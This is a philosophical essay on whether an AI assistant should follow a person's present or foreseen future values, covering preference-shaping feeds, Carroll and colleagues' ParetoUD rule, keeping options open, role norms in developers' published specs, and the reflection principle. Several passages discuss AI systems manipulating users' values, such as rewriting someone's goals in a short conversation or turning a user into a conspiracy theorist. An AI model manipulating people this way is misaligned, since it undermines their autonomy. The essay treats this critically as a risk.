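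When the first woman asks her AI to keep the money in the family, it should do so. The second woman is just as sincere, and it seems harsh for an AI to disregard her considered wishes because of what she used to read. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) points towards a milder response. It argues that the more power a system has to shape preferences, the stronger the requirements should be for disclosure, reflective endorsement, reversibility and a chance to contest the influence. The AI could show her what the feed did and suggest that she spend some months reading more widely before making any permanent arrangement. If she is still a conservative afterwards, there is much better reason to call the view her own, although the feed may also have shaped how she reads.

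The process view gives less clear guidance when she is 22. An AI might be 90% sure that she will become a conservative, with a 30% chance that it happens through argument and a 60% chance that it happens through the feed. Her later values would have authority only if she reached them through argument, so the AI has to consider how she will change as well as where she will end up. Even if argument were certain to persuade her, that would be a reason to obey her at 50, but it would not settle whether she should hold back a gift at 22. Except for aspirants, the process view needs a further rule about when future values count. One option is Pettigrew's weighted sum, with little or no weight for selves that manipulation produced.

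### When a conversation does the work of brainwashing

People usually judge a process that changes someone's values by its type, approving of conversation and disapproving of brainwashing. In "New circumstances, new values?", Armstrong pointed out that most moral and legal thinking since the Enlightenment has found nothing wrong with a pleasant ten-minute talk between people who disagree. But he thought that an AI might be able to rewrite someone's goals in that time. People have fallen in love faster, and nobody knows how hard it would be to cause such a change deliberately.

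Armstrong concluded that an AI cannot rely on people's stated approval or on the acceptance implied by their choices. People approve of short conversations partly because they assume that nothing drastic will come of them, and it is hard to tell how much they would still approve if that assumption were false. A woman who agrees to talk to an AI about property has agreed only to the conversation as she understands it, not to a change in her values.

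Ammann's features still apply here because they do not depend on whether the method is a conversation or a drug. If the AI can change the woman's goals before she notices anything to resist, she cannot redirect the process. Spreading the same conversation over months, with breaks in which she could talk to people who disagree, would help, but a sufficiently skilled persuader could plan for the breaks. The ability to turn back is a good safeguard only if the AI cannot predict and control whether she will use it. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* finds mounting evidence that AI can influence its users.

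### Whose standards judge the process?

Calling Daniel's change legitimate means valuing self-direction, which some people value more than others. In a community that prizes obedience to tradition, Daniel's private experiment might seem the less trustworthy way to acquire a value. In *Can We Change Values?*, an episode of the podcast Minds Almost Meeting, Callard told her co-host, the economist Robin Hanson, that a person can question one value only while holding another fixed. If her dresses fill her bedroom and she wonders whether she buys too many, she is assuming that space in the bedroom matters. Hanson replied that the same is true of beliefs. People test each belief by relying on other beliefs, and this does not make the testing incoherent.

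Hanson's reply shows that judging a process is possible, but it does not show which values to hold fixed. Ammann offers a reason to choose self-direction. People who had to design a society without knowing their own place in it would want to protect everyone's freedom to develop new values. This should persuade anyone unsure what she will come to care about, but it is less likely to persuade a believer who is certain his faith is true and might prefer a society that protected it.

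One practical advantage of process standards is that people who disagree about outcomes can often share them. A radical and a conservative will disagree about whether it is good to become a conservative, but both can object to the feed, since either side could use one.

An AI could also ask the same person before and after the change. *Big Decisions* (2006), a later version of Ullmann-Margalit's essay, mentions a man who hesitated to have children because his friends had all become boring when they did. He eventually had a child, became boring as he had feared, and was happy. Ullmann-Margalit wondered who was entitled to say whether he had chosen rightly. If the AI needs only a verdict on the process, it does not have to choose between the man before the change and the man after it, because both can agree that he knew what was likely to happen and decided freely.

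The believer may also disagree with his later self about whether the process was a good one. At 20, he might think that years among sceptics corrupt a person, and at 30 he might call the same years an education. Letting him decide at 20 would bind him to the standards he had then for changing his mind, but if he decides at 30, he will be judging the change by values it gave him, as Elsa did.

### Conversions that people cherish

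Some of the changes that people value most would do badly on these tests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives the example of falling in love, which tends to change a person's preferences, her plans and how she lives. People don't reason their way into love, and they can't stop it at will. Pettigrew's Brenda found God when she went to see the *Pietà*, though she hadn't set out to. If only self-directed changes have authority, an AI should disregard what Brenda and the person in love now care about most.

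Ammann can partly avoid this result, because she does not claim that every change is either legitimate or illegitimate. But an AI would still have to decide whether to send for Brenda's priest. A more useful reply is to look at a longer period. A woman who falls in love in a week may have years to notice what the relationship is doing to her, talk to friends and leave. If she stays, she has had time to judge for herself a change that she did not begin. The cult tries to prevent its members from doing this. Brenda dies before she can reconsider, so this reply does not cover her.

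For Brenda, it seems more important that nobody was using the sculpture to control her. An AI that made someone fall in love in ten minutes could leave that person just as grateful, so Brenda's gratitude cannot be what makes the change acceptable. Hoping to change another person's mind cannot be enough to make the change unacceptable, because missionaries hope to do that, and so did Daniel's friend if she wanted company at concerts. But most people can listen to a missionary, argue back and go home unconvinced.

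## The view that the AI should not choose between present and later values

People often help one another through changes of heart without first deciding whether a person's earlier or later self has authority. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) hope that AI assistants can do something similar, although they doubt that anyone can define the best behaviour once preferences change. In one of their examples, Alice has health problems and asks her AI to help her eat well and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget all that and order her fast food.

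On this fifth view, the AI doesn't need to rank Alice's present and later values. It could act only in ways she would welcome under both, keep her options open until she has made up her mind, or do what a good assistant would do.

### Acting only where every self gains

Carroll and colleagues represent each self a person could become as a reward function, R_θ, where θ stands for a state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each self judges everything the AI does, including what it does while the person is in some other state of mind. If π is the AI's policy, EU_θ(π) is the total reward that self θ would expect from it. The benchmark is π₀, the policy of doing nothing. Carroll and colleagues call a policy "unambiguously desirable" if

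EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π₀) for every θ the person could come to have.

Doing nothing always passes this test, so they also require that no other policy that passes is better for one self and at least as good for all the rest. They call the combined rule ParetoUD, after the economist Vilfredo Pareto and the initials of "unambiguous desirability".

Suppose an AI can help the believer with one of four plans for his giving, and that he will give nothing without its help.

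| Plan | Value to the believer | Value to the unbeliever |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pledge to the church | 10 | −6 |
| Church food bank | 8 | 1 |
| Well-run hospital | 6 | 5 |
| Badly run hospital | 4 | 4 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |

ParetoUD excludes the pledge because the unbeliever would rather the AI had done nothing. It also excludes the badly run hospital and giving nothing, because both selves prefer the well-run hospital. The food bank and the well-run hospital remain.

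The rule needs no weights, and each self compares plans only on its own scale. Doubling all the unbeliever's numbers would not change its result, though it could reverse the result of Pettigrew's weighted sum. But ParetoUD does not settle the choice between the food bank and the hospital, on which the two selves disagree. Carroll and colleagues break such ties arbitrarily and suggest that later work might use voting rules to share the gains fairly.

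They illustrate the rule with Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Taylor would prefer cooking after becoming a cook and teaching after becoming a teacher, but all of Taylor's possible selves agree that staying stuck is worst. The AI may therefore encourage either career. This seems to benefit Taylor, though an arbitrary choice between the two would then decide who Taylor becomes.

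### Why the rule often permits only inaction

Every possible self has a veto under ParetoUD, however unlikely that self is. A 1% chance that the believer will lose his faith blocks the pledge just as a 99% chance would. Being able to cancel the pledge might not help, because the unbeliever may also object to the early payments as a waste, although he believed in the church when he made them.

The selves with a veto also include any that the AI itself could create. Carroll and colleagues describe Bob, whose AI can turn him into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. As he is, Bob never wants to see them, but as a conspiracy theorist he would always want to. ParetoUD tells the AI to do nothing, which seems right. In two of their other examples, inaction is less attractive:

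- Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he does nothing about it. An AI could motivate him, but once he was a poet he would dislike the life. ParetoUD tells the AI to leave him alone.
- The user of an AI personal trainer welcomes a nudge to exercise when she is energetic and would rather not have one when she is tired. ParetoUD tells the trainer never to nudge her.

Carroll and colleagues accept that the rule is too conservative for many settings. For example, a personal trainer that never nudges anyone has little purpose. They also suggest that if an AI has no unambiguously good action available, its designers should ask whether to build it at all.

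The problem would be worse with real people, because they could come to hold many different values. The believer might become an ascetic who thinks comfort corrupts the soul, and this possible self would veto help finding a cheaper mortgage. Designers could limit the veto to selves that are reasonably likely, or to selves that arise without manipulation. Either limit would make the rule more useful, but the designers would be deciding which selves count.

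Doing nothing can also favour one self over another. The table assumes that the believer gives nothing without the AI's help. Suppose instead that his pastor has the pledge form ready, and the believer will sign it unless the AI suggests something else. The benchmark is now 10 for the believer and −6 for the unbeliever. The food bank gives the believer only 8, so he vetoes it. He vetoes the hospital for the same reason, and the AI must let him sign. The rule now protects the believer instead of the unbeliever, even though his values and the four plans are the same.

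Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that inaction is hard to define in practice and that their approach risks favoring it. If an AI has managed someone's savings for twenty years, "doing nothing" could mean leaving the investments as they are, selling them or handing the account to somebody else, and the person might prefer different options at different times.

### Asking, and keeping options open

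An AI that doesn't know what someone wants can ask, and asking is most useful before a step that is hard to undo. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, gives the example of an assistant that misunderstands a request to clean up a user's desktop and deletes all the files.

When Alice asks for fast food, the AI could remind her of her earlier request and ask whether she still wants it to refuse. This would help if she had forgotten. But she would be answering while she wants fast food, so asking once leaves the decision to her present values. The AI can consult her later self only by asking again later, which is useful only if she still has a choice to make. So an AI that relies on asking also has reason to keep people's options open.

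Suppose the radical can give her inheritance to a tenants' fund now, lend it to the fund with the right to recall it, or leave it in the bank. In five years she will decide what to do with whatever money she still controls. She will be a conservative by then with probability *p*. The values she holds then determine how each outcome is scored.

| Choice now | If still a radical | If a conservative | Expected value |
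| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Give | 100 | −60 | 100 − 160p |
| Lend | 90 | −20 | 90 − 110p |
| Wait | 70 | 0 | 70 − 70p |

If she remains a radical, waiting leads to a loss of 30, because tenants whom the fund could have helped will have lost their homes. Lending leads to a loss of only 10, because the fund can use the money but has to be careful with it. If she becomes a conservative, she recalls the loan but dislikes what the fund did with it.

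Giving is best if *p* is below 1/5, lending is best between 1/5 and 1/2, and waiting is best above 1/2. With a forecast of 90%, giving scores −44, lending −9 and waiting 7. If the fund did not accept loans, waiting would be better than giving once *p* was above 1/3. More generally, waiting beats an irreversible gift when

p × L > (1 − p) × c

where L is how bad the gift would look to her if she changed and c is the cost of delay if she did not. If many tenants were facing eviction next month, delay might cost 80 instead of 30. Waiting would then beat giving only if *p* was above 4/7, and would beat lending only if it was above 7/9.

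This calculation scores every outcome by her later values, so it is not neutral between her two selves, though it looks neutral because it leaves the decision until she knows which of them she will be. By her values at 22, the gift is worth 100 whatever happens to her afterwards, and waiting is worth at most 70. A radical who is sure of her politics would therefore give the money away now, however likely her values were to change, and an AI that advised her to wait would be favoring the values she may come to have over the ones she has.

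Her present self has a reason to wait if she might learn something. Suppose *p* is the chance that she will discover that the fund's projects get tenants evicted. She would then regret the gift by the values she holds now, so both her present and later selves can accept the calculation. Keeping options open is therefore much easier to defend when the expected change comes from learning a fact than when new values replace the old ones.

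Some options also expire. If a 38-year-old woman can't decide whether to have a child and an AI repeatedly advises her to wait, she may become unable to have one before she decides. Even when an option stays open, a person's values can always change again, so the AI needs a rule for when the person has waited long enough. The inequality provides one if the AI can estimate *p* for each further delay, but only after someone has decided to judge the options by the person's later values.

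### Following the norms of a role

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues propose that an AI should not aim to satisfy anyone's preferences, present or later. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that preferences vary with time and context. It is unclear what it would mean for an AI to be aligned with a person's preferences once those have changed. They conclude that an assistant that helps with many parts of someone's life can't take preferences as its target.

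Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead that each AI system meet the standards appropriate to its social role. A system with one narrow task should meet the standards for that task, and a general-purpose assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant. Everyone with a stake should negotiate and agree on these standards. Because people's values differ so much, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect many AI systems with different standards, rather than one system that pursues everyone's combined preferences.

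A financial adviser, for example, should explain the risks of an investment and disclose any commission. She can do both without calculating how satisfied her client will be over his lifetime. She also has nothing to gain by making the client easier to satisfy, because her duties stay the same whatever he wants.

If preferences rest on reasons, a good adviser can also ask why they changed. Suppose the radical says at 30 that she no longer wants to support the tenants' fund. She may have heard about the evictions, in which case the adviser could look for a better fund. But if she has stopped caring about tenants, she won't want a better fund either. An AI that recorded only a lower preference for the fund could not tell these two cases apart.

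People might agree on standards for clients whose values change. One person's younger and older selves can't negotiate, but a society contains people of every age, including many who have lost a faith or changed political sides. A standard that 22-year-olds and 50-year-olds both accept has some claim to be fair to a client at both ages. This seems an advantage over asking an individual to set the terms for her own future, although the negotiators may still share a prejudice against conversion or in favour of prudence.

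### What the developers have published

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes the character and behaviour the company intends for its Claude AI models. It says Claude should respect users' right to make decisions about their own lives. If Claude disagrees with how a user wants something done, it can voice its concerns but should still respect the user's wishes. It should give weight to users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, without being paternalistic.

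Anthropic treats reliance on Claude as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For instance, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but the case is different if she has said she wants to improve her skills. If a request is genuinely ambiguous, Claude should ask.

These principles draw on several views. Endorsement on reflection is a modest form of idealising. Taking account of her wish to improve means following a meta-preference she already has. Respect for her decisions mostly favours her present values. Anthropic comes closest to the role view, because it asks Claude to balance these considerations as a good friend or professional would and generally prefers good judgement to strict rules. It is furthest from ParetoUD, because it holds that unhelpfulness is never "trivially 'safe'" and that the risks of too much caution are as real as the risks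 of harm.

OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which introduced an earlier version of its document, also describes a role. Models should help users make their own best decisions, as a "high-integrity human assistant" would. They should avoid steering users with an agenda, but should also try to understand users' goals, clarify uncertain details and give critical feedback. Users and developers can override most of the guidelines. This is the role view, but it leans more towards present values because the user's own instructions settle so much. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list an August 2026 update to the document that clarified, among other things, how models should handle false or unsupported premises, such as the radical's belief that the fund helps tenants.

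Neither company's document is quite what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have in mind, because the developers decide what goes into it. Amanda Askell, of Anthropic, wrote most of the constitution, with contributions from others inside and outside the company. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, publishing the Spec gives people a reference point for criticising the company's approach and helping to improve it. That is useful, but people who can criticise a standard have not necessarily agreed to it, and one of OpenAI's listed goals is to maintain its own licence to operate.

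### When the client changes

The norms of a role can replace a ranking of a person's present and later selves only if they cover clients who change, and the norms for human advisers often do. When the radical at 22 asks to give her money away, a good adviser makes sure she understands that the gift is final, perhaps mentions that people's politics often shift with age, and suggests the loan. If she still wants to give the money, the adviser arranges it. When she asks at 50 to leave everything to her children, the adviser helps with that too, without reproaching her or trying to recover the earlier gift.

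Under these norms, each self decides while it is the client. This is close to the view that present values decide, with the present moving forward as the person ages. The adviser therefore still ranks the selves, though in a way most people find familiar and fair. The norms also require the adviser to explain and warn as well as obey.

Other roles rank the selves differently. Trustees follow the terms on which they received the money, even if the person who set up the trust has since changed their mind. The Russian nobleman could have appointed trustees to give his land to the peasants, and they would have had no reason to obey him in middle age. Alice's first request similarly asks the AI to act less like a waiter and more like a strict dietician. If she later dismisses the dietician and asks for a waiter, the norms of being a waiter and the norms of being a dietician conflict, and neither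 set settles which role the AI now has. Someone has to decide whether people can change an assistant's role at any time, or whether some appointments should outlast a change of mind. (Advance instructions about medical treatment raise the same question.)

Existing norms developed for advisers with limited foresight. Doctors face a version of the problem when a young adult without children asks to be sterilised. Many doctors explain that some patients later regret the operation, but respect the patient's decision. Others refuse, which some patients consider paternalistic. Both groups rely on what happens to patients in general, whereas an AI might be 90% sure that a particular patient will want children by the age of 35. A norm for such an AI would have to specify how reliable a forecast must be before the AI volunteers it, and whether the patient can ask not to be told.

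## Loss of faith and whether a foreseen change is a discovery

The weight the believer should now give to the forecast that he will lose his faith depends partly on whether he will change his mind at university because of evidence or only because of new company. Faith combines a belief, that God exists, with values such as devotion and obedience. Philosophers have fairly exact rules for when a belief that someone expects to hold should affect what they believe now. It is less clear whether similar rules apply to values.

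### The reflection principle

The best known of these rules is the reflection principle, which the philosopher Bas van Fraassen (1995) defended in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, having proposed it in 1984. In symbols, it is

P(A | P′(A) = x) = x

Here P is a person's present probability for some claim A, and P′ is the probability she will give it at a later time. On the supposition that she will be 20% sure of A next year, she should be 20% sure of it now. If she does not know what she will think next year, her present probability must equal the average of the ones she might have then, each weighted by how likely she is to have it:

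P(A) = Σₓ x · P(P′(A) = x)

Van Fraassen's example is a weather forecaster who announces a 50% chance of rain on the evening news. A listener studies his methods and finds that, whatever data come in overnight, the morning forecast will be below 20%. The listener doesn't know whether it will rain, but can tell that the evening forecast is faulty, because the forecaster should already have given a lower figure.

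The averaging rule also follows from conditionalisation, the standard account of learning from evidence. When someone learns E, her new probability for A should be the one she previously gave A on the supposition that E was true. By the laws of probability, her present probability for A is the average of the probabilities she might come to have, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. She can expect evidence to change her probability, but she cannot expect it to raise or lower that probability on average, because then she should have changed it already.

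Now take a believer who is 90% sure that God exists and is thinking of reading the best critics of religion. He expects, with probability 0.8, that the books would leave him only 20% sure. With probability 0.2, they would leave him 95% sure. His average later belief is

0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 95% = 35%

This is a long way from 90%. If he trusts the books to inform him, he has misstated his present confidence and should be 35% sure. If he really is 90% sure, he either thinks the books would corrupt his judgement or is wrong about how they would affect him. A believer who is 90% sure and trusts his reading can give at most a one-in-eight chance to ending up 20% sure, and the chance can be that high only if he would otherwise end up completely certain.

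Van Fraassen also gave a looser version for people whose opinions are vague. It requires only that a person's present opinion lie within the range of opinions she might come to have. The believer passes, since 90% lies between 20% and 95%. Few people could put an exact figure on their faith, so the looser version may be fairer. But if a man says he is nearly certain of something, and also that he would very probably change his mind after reading a few good books, he still needs to explain why he is so certain now.

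Pruss (2012) argued in *Van Fraassen's Reflection Principle* that the principle is plausible only if each body of evidence supports exactly one rational degree of belief. Many people doubt that this is true of religion. If the same evidence can reasonably leave one person 90% sure and another 20% sure, the believer might go from 90% to 20% without learning anything or making a mistake. His later doubt would be reasonable, but it would give him no reason to doubt now.

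### When an expected belief deserves no deference

The philosopher David Christensen imagined a drug, LSQ, that makes people 99% sure they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone who knows she will take it tonight knows what she will believe tomorrow, but she should not believe it now.

*Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) discusses this case along with five other kinds of counterexample, and proposes that a person has to obey the principle only if she is certain that she will update by conditionalising and that the evidence she updates on will be true. The first condition fails if LSQ produces the belief directly, and the second fails if LSQ makes her accept false evidence, such as a voice from the clouds telling her that she can fly.

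Forgetting breaks the first condition too. In William Talbott's example, a diner eating spaghetti knows that she will later forget the meal and remember only that she has spaghetti about one night in ten. She will then think it 10% likely that she had it that night, but while eating she should still trust what she sees on her plate. Faith can fade in a similar way if the believer's confidence rests on an experience in prayer that he will remember less and less clearly. He will come to doubt because he has lost evidence. *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle* (Spohn 2023) treats the original principle as covering learning and other favourable changes, and adds a backward-looking principle for forgetting and other unfavourable ones.

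One of Briggs's examples is almost the believer's case in reverse. An agnostic is considering a doctorate at William James University, where all the professors are voluntarists, who think that people can to some extent choose what to believe. She is 90% sure that studying there would make her a theist. If she thinks the university would ruin her standards of evidence, the forecast gives her no evidence about God. If she thinks it would teach her to notice a kind of evidence she now misses, she should move towards theism before she enrols. If she expects some of each, she should move part of the way.

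The believer could see his own university in any of these ways, and he cannot work out which is right from statistics about other students. Briggs discusses a scientist in a small town who believes she has made a great discovery, but knows that most such scientists come to doubt theirs within three months, and that their doubts are justified. Briggs accepts that she should lower her confidence now, provided she expects the coming evidence to be true and not misleading. But the number of students who lose their faith does not alone show whether their doubts were justified.

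For mixed cases, Briggs replaces the principle with a corrected version:

P(A | P′(A) = x) = x − Dₓ

Dₓ is how far she expects her later confidence, x, to exceed what her evidence will then support. It is negative if she expects to be underconfident. In one example, a magician has tossed a coin, and his friend is 90% sure that he knows how it landed. He is so persuasive that she will believe whatever he tells her. If she supposes that she will become certain of heads, she should now be 95% sure that the coin landed heads, because there is a 90% chance that he knows and, if he doesn't, a 50% chance that he guesses correctly. The correction D is therefore 5 percentage points.

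The same method shows how much corruption the believer has to expect. Let *t* be the chance that, if the critics leave him 20% sure, they will have persuaded him fairly. If they have misled him instead, assume that his evidence will still support 90%. His confidence now should be

0.8 × [20%*t* + 90%(1 − *t*)] + 0.2 × 95% = 91% − 56%*t*

If he thinks fair persuasion and trickery are equally likely, he should be 63% sure. To remain 90% sure, he has to put the chance of fair persuasion at about 2%. So to keep his present confidence, he has to believe not only that the critics are a bad influence but that they would almost never persuade him fairly, which is hard to justify before he has read them.

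The believer cannot count on his mistakes cancelling out, because he expects to err towards doubt. Mitchell Green and Christopher Hitchcock, who defend van Fraassen's principle in *Reflections on reflection* (1994), describe a man, Rational Joe, who sometimes misjudges evidence but does not expect to err more in one direction than the other. The average of the beliefs Joe might later hold is therefore still a good guide.

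Van Fraassen argues that in such cases a person should do more than predict her own irrationality. He imagines a scientist who rejects materialism but discovers that a dietary deficiency causes people to accept it, and that her own diet will have this deficiency for the next five years. She should resolve to change her mind only for good reasons. If the deficiency is too strong for her to keep that resolution, van Fraassen doubts that her later statements will express her opinion at all. By the same reasoning, a believer who expects bad arguments to fool him should read more carefully and then lower the 0.8.

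That is good advice about a particular argument, but it helps less against five years of living among people who never pray. As Briggs says in reply to Green and Hitchcock, people notice faults in their own thinking that they suspect they cannot correct, and admitting this can hardly be wrong.

### When only the AI foresees the change

The believer who is leaving his small town for university expects to keep his faith. His AI predicts that he will lose it. It might base this on data about thousands of similar young men, or it might know the arguments and historical evidence he will meet at university and have worked out how he would respond.

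In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2007) imagines a friend who starts with the same beliefs and desires as you and then acquires more information. The friend isn't allowed to share the information but can advise you what to do. Arntzenius thinks you should surely follow the advice, and should trust your better-informed later self for the same reason. Schwarz makes the underlying point in a blog post, *Desire Reflection*, where he says that the fact that there is evidence for something is itself evidence for it. If the AI can truthfully tell the believer that he will meet strong evidence against his faith, he should become less confident in his faith before he sees that evidence.

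An AI differs from Arntzenius's friend in two important ways. First, it may not share the believer's starting point. He may give great weight to scripture or to the testimony of people he admires, and the AI would have to consider how the new evidence looks to someone who does. Second, the AI is usually free to show him the evidence. It makes sense to trust a friend's advice when the friend cannot explain it, but the believer has much less reason to follow an AI that could explain its advice and chooses not to.

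The AI also has to separate the two grounds for its forecast. Suppose it finds a 0.3 chance that sound arguments will leave him 20% sure. There is a further 0.5 chance that new friends and missed services will have the same effect, although his evidence would still support 90%. Otherwise, he will end up 95% sure. The forecast is still an 80% chance of losing his faith, but his confidence now should be

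0.3 × 20% + 0.5 × 90% + 0.2 × 95% = 70%

This can change what he should do even if his values stay the same. Suppose he values a gift to a seminary at 10 if God exists and at −6 if not, because the seminary would then be teaching something false. He values a gift to a hospital at 6 either way. If he is 90% sure that God exists, the seminary gift has an expected value of 8.4, so he should choose it. At 75% the two gifts are worth the same, and at 70% the seminary gift is worth only 5.2, so he should choose the hospital.

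Even so, the AI should give him the arguments about God and let him judge them, rather than quietly send the money to the hospital. Anyone can find out which box holds Fred's diamond by opening it, but the 70% figure depends on the AI's judgement of which arguments are sound, and thoughtful people have disagreed about that for centuries. If he asks only for the conclusion, the AI should tell him how much of the forecast rests on evidence and how much on the influence of the people he will spend time with.

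An AI that already has the evidence learns nothing more about God by predicting what the believer will think. The reflection principle is for people who have a forecast but lack the evidence behind it. The AI would do better to ask what the evidence supports given the believer's starting point, which is part of working out his idealised beliefs.

### The believer who would rather not look

Armstrong described a believer who complicates this advice. The man wants to go on believing for ever. He flinches from certain sceptical arguments, but he is sure that his god would protect him from doubt if he looked into them. When asked, he says that he does not want to doubt his god but does want to learn the truth. Armstrong stipulated that the man's faith is mistaken, so for him learning the truth would mean doubting his god.

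The believer thinks his god exists, so he expects that learning the truth would strengthen his faith. Unlike the man who expected to end up 20% sure, he also satisfies the reflection principle, because he is sure now and expects to still be sure after reading the sceptics.

His flinching suggests he isn't quite so confident. Someone who was certain an argument would leave him unmoved might find it boring or offensive, but would have little reason to fear it. An AI could take his avoidance as a sign that part of him expects the argument to persuade him. But it should be cautious, since people also avoid arguments they expect to be painful or insulting. A widow might refuse to read a book attacking her late husband without suspecting it is true.

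Merely hearing the AI's forecast might also weaken his faith, which is what he asked to avoid. He thinks that his god protects believers from doubt, so if the AI has good reason to predict that the sceptics would shake him, that is some evidence against his god as he conceives of it.

Neither of his answers settles what the AI should do, because each assumes that his god exists. A better question is whether he would want to know if his god did not exist. If he would, the AI has his permission to show him the sceptical arguments, although it could still let him choose when. If he would rather believe happily and falsely, he really does prefer faith to truth, and a correct argument against his god would not show that preference to be mistaken. Many believers might be unable to answer, because they cannot seriously imagine that their god does not exist. If he is one of them, the AI should answer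 honestly when he asks about the arguments, but it has no clear permission to press them on him.

### Whether the apostate is the believer's heir

If the believer does lose his faith, his values may have changed, or only his beliefs. Commenters on an online forum argued at length about which. One compared him to a child who comes home expecting a cake his mother promised to bake and finds that she was too busy. The child's plans change, and he may bake a cake himself, but he likes cake as much as before. Likewise, a believer who learns that there is no God would find that the world contains less of what he values. He might then pursue what he had really wanted from religion, such as a sense of purpose. On this view, the unbeliever is the same agent with better information, and is therefore the believer's natural successor.

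Another commenter replied that the believer understands the world itself in terms of God, whereas cake is only one item in the child's world, so the believer's values cannot simply carry over to a world without God. He said the believer would see becoming an apostate as a kind of death and would not recognise the apostate as a legitimate successor, even though the apostate may legally be the same person and may insist that nothing important has changed. His opponent answered that religions encourage their members to think this way because it keeps them from leaving, and that people who have left often disagree.

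The apostate's denial and the believer's refusal to recognise him are both weaker evidence than they look, since each comes from a person whose standing is in dispute. It seems more useful to consider the believer's commitments separately. He may give to the poor because he cares about them, and would do so with or without God. He may keep a fast only because he thinks God commands it, and will stop when he no longer thinks so. In both cases, a discovery explains whatever changes. But he may also love God himself, as people love a parent. The cake comparison fits this love badly, because the child who loses a cake can want another, but there may be nothing else for the believer's love to attach to.

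Some believers might also go on worshipping. One participant in the dispute held that a god who does not physically exist can remain central to a person's thinking, as an ideal or an imagined companion. This is a minority form of religion, but it shows that even a decisive factual discovery need not determine what happens to a value.

A similar dispute arose over a child who thinks that eating a lot of sweets would be wonderful, eats them, feels sick and no longer wants to. One participant said that the child's brain had changed what he values. The other said that the child had corrected an ill-considered opinion, though he thought the two descriptions compatible. The correction seems real, because the child had not known how he would feel. But experience can't always be trusted to correct people. The first participant would not try tobacco in case he became addicted. Smoking teaches a person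 what nicotine feels like and changes what he wants at the same time, much as Briggs's agnostic might learn from the university and also pick up bad habits there.

University could both teach the believer something and change what he cares about. He may discover that he enjoys Sundays without church, which he could not have known at home. He would then know something about the life he would be giving up if he stayed, but the more he enjoys those Sundays, the less he may care about going to church.

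### A reflection principle for desires

Van Fraassen thought the reflection principle applied to values as well as beliefs. He imagined a boy called Pierino who values one block at three marbles and knows that in a year he will value one marble at three blocks. Today he would trade three marbles for one block, and in a year he would give nine blocks to get the marbles back. He can foresee that he would end up with the same marbles and eight fewer blocks.

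Arntzenius stated the rule for desires in general:

D₁(X) = E₁[D₂(X)]

D₁(X) is how desirable a person finds X now, and the right-hand side is her present expectation of how desirable she will find it later. The rule allows for changes of taste, so someone can like bananas today and know that he will like oranges tomorrow. But it rules out his wanting a banana for tomorrow's lunch while knowing that tomorrow morning he will want an orange for that same lunch.

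The believer breaks this rule if he wants his donations at 30 to go to the church but expects that at 30 he will want them to go elsewhere. Like Pierino, he could lose money by paying to set up an arrangement and paying again to cancel it. But this possible loss does not show which desire is mistaken. He could avoid it by deferring to his later self, by binding himself now, or, as Arntzenius notes, by foreseeing this and refusing to make the first payment. Parfit's young socialist can foresee his later conservatism and still think it will be a mistake, and the fact that he can be exploited does not show that he is wrong.

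Arntzenius found the full rule attractive but relied only on a weaker one, that a person should not foreseeably change what she wants merely by updating on evidence. His argument from the better-informed friend supports only the weaker rule, because the friend shares the person's desires. The young man's later self might be better informed, but will also want different things.

Even the weaker rule needs care. Schwarz describes a woman who can buy a lottery ticket for $1 with a 50% chance of winning $1,000. If she doesn't buy it, a clerical error gives her a 1-in-10,000 chance of winning anyway. She should obviously buy. Later she learns whether she has won, but has forgotten whether she bought the ticket. Whether she has won or lost, she will hope that she didn't buy it, since she would then be a dollar richer. An AI that consulted only her predicted later wishes would therefore advise her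 not to buy.

Schwarz concludes that the averaging version of the rule fails for desires even when someone only learns facts. He accepts a version closer to van Fraassen's original. If she supposes that she will later desire X to degree x because she has responded properly to evidence, then under that supposition she should desire X to degree x now. In the lottery, supposing that she will later value not buying at $1,000 means supposing that she wins without a ticket, which she would value at $1,000 today. Arntzenius's own positive result concerns information that a person could get before acting, and the outcome of a lottery is not available then.

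A comment on Schwarz's post points out a limit that matters more for values. A runner faces high hurdles today and low hurdles tomorrow. Tomorrow she will rightly believe that the hurdles on the track are easy to clear, but she should not believe it today. Schwarz agreed that the principle makes no sense for claims whose truth can change in the meantime. "A religious life would suit me" may be such a claim. It could be true of a believer at 20 and false at 30 because he has changed, in which case his opinion at 30, though correct, is not evidence about what suits him at 20. The truth of "God exists" does not change in this way, so if he comes to reject it for good reasons, those reasons were already good when he believed it.

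### Refining values one already has

Some changes in values come from thinking more carefully about what one already cares about. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) proved that under certain conditions a person should expect to benefit from such thinking. In their example, an arborist and a baker both claim a rare orange and think that one can gain only at the other's expense. When they think in more detail, they find that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so each can have what matters most to them.

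In the mathematical model, a person starts with an option A that she values as a whole, and then distinguishes two ways of carrying it out. After the refinement she values them at u₁ and u₂, and *q* is the probability she gives to the first, on the supposition that she does A. London and Mohseni assume that

U₀(A) = E[*q*u₁ + (1 − *q*)u₂]

so her present value for A equals the value she expects to give it after thinking further. They call this the refinement reflection principle. They also assume that she sees some chance that the two versions will differ in value. The proof is then short. Before refining A she gets the average of the two versions, and afterwards she can choose the better one. The larger of two numbers is never less than their average and is greater whenever they differ, so she must expect to gain.

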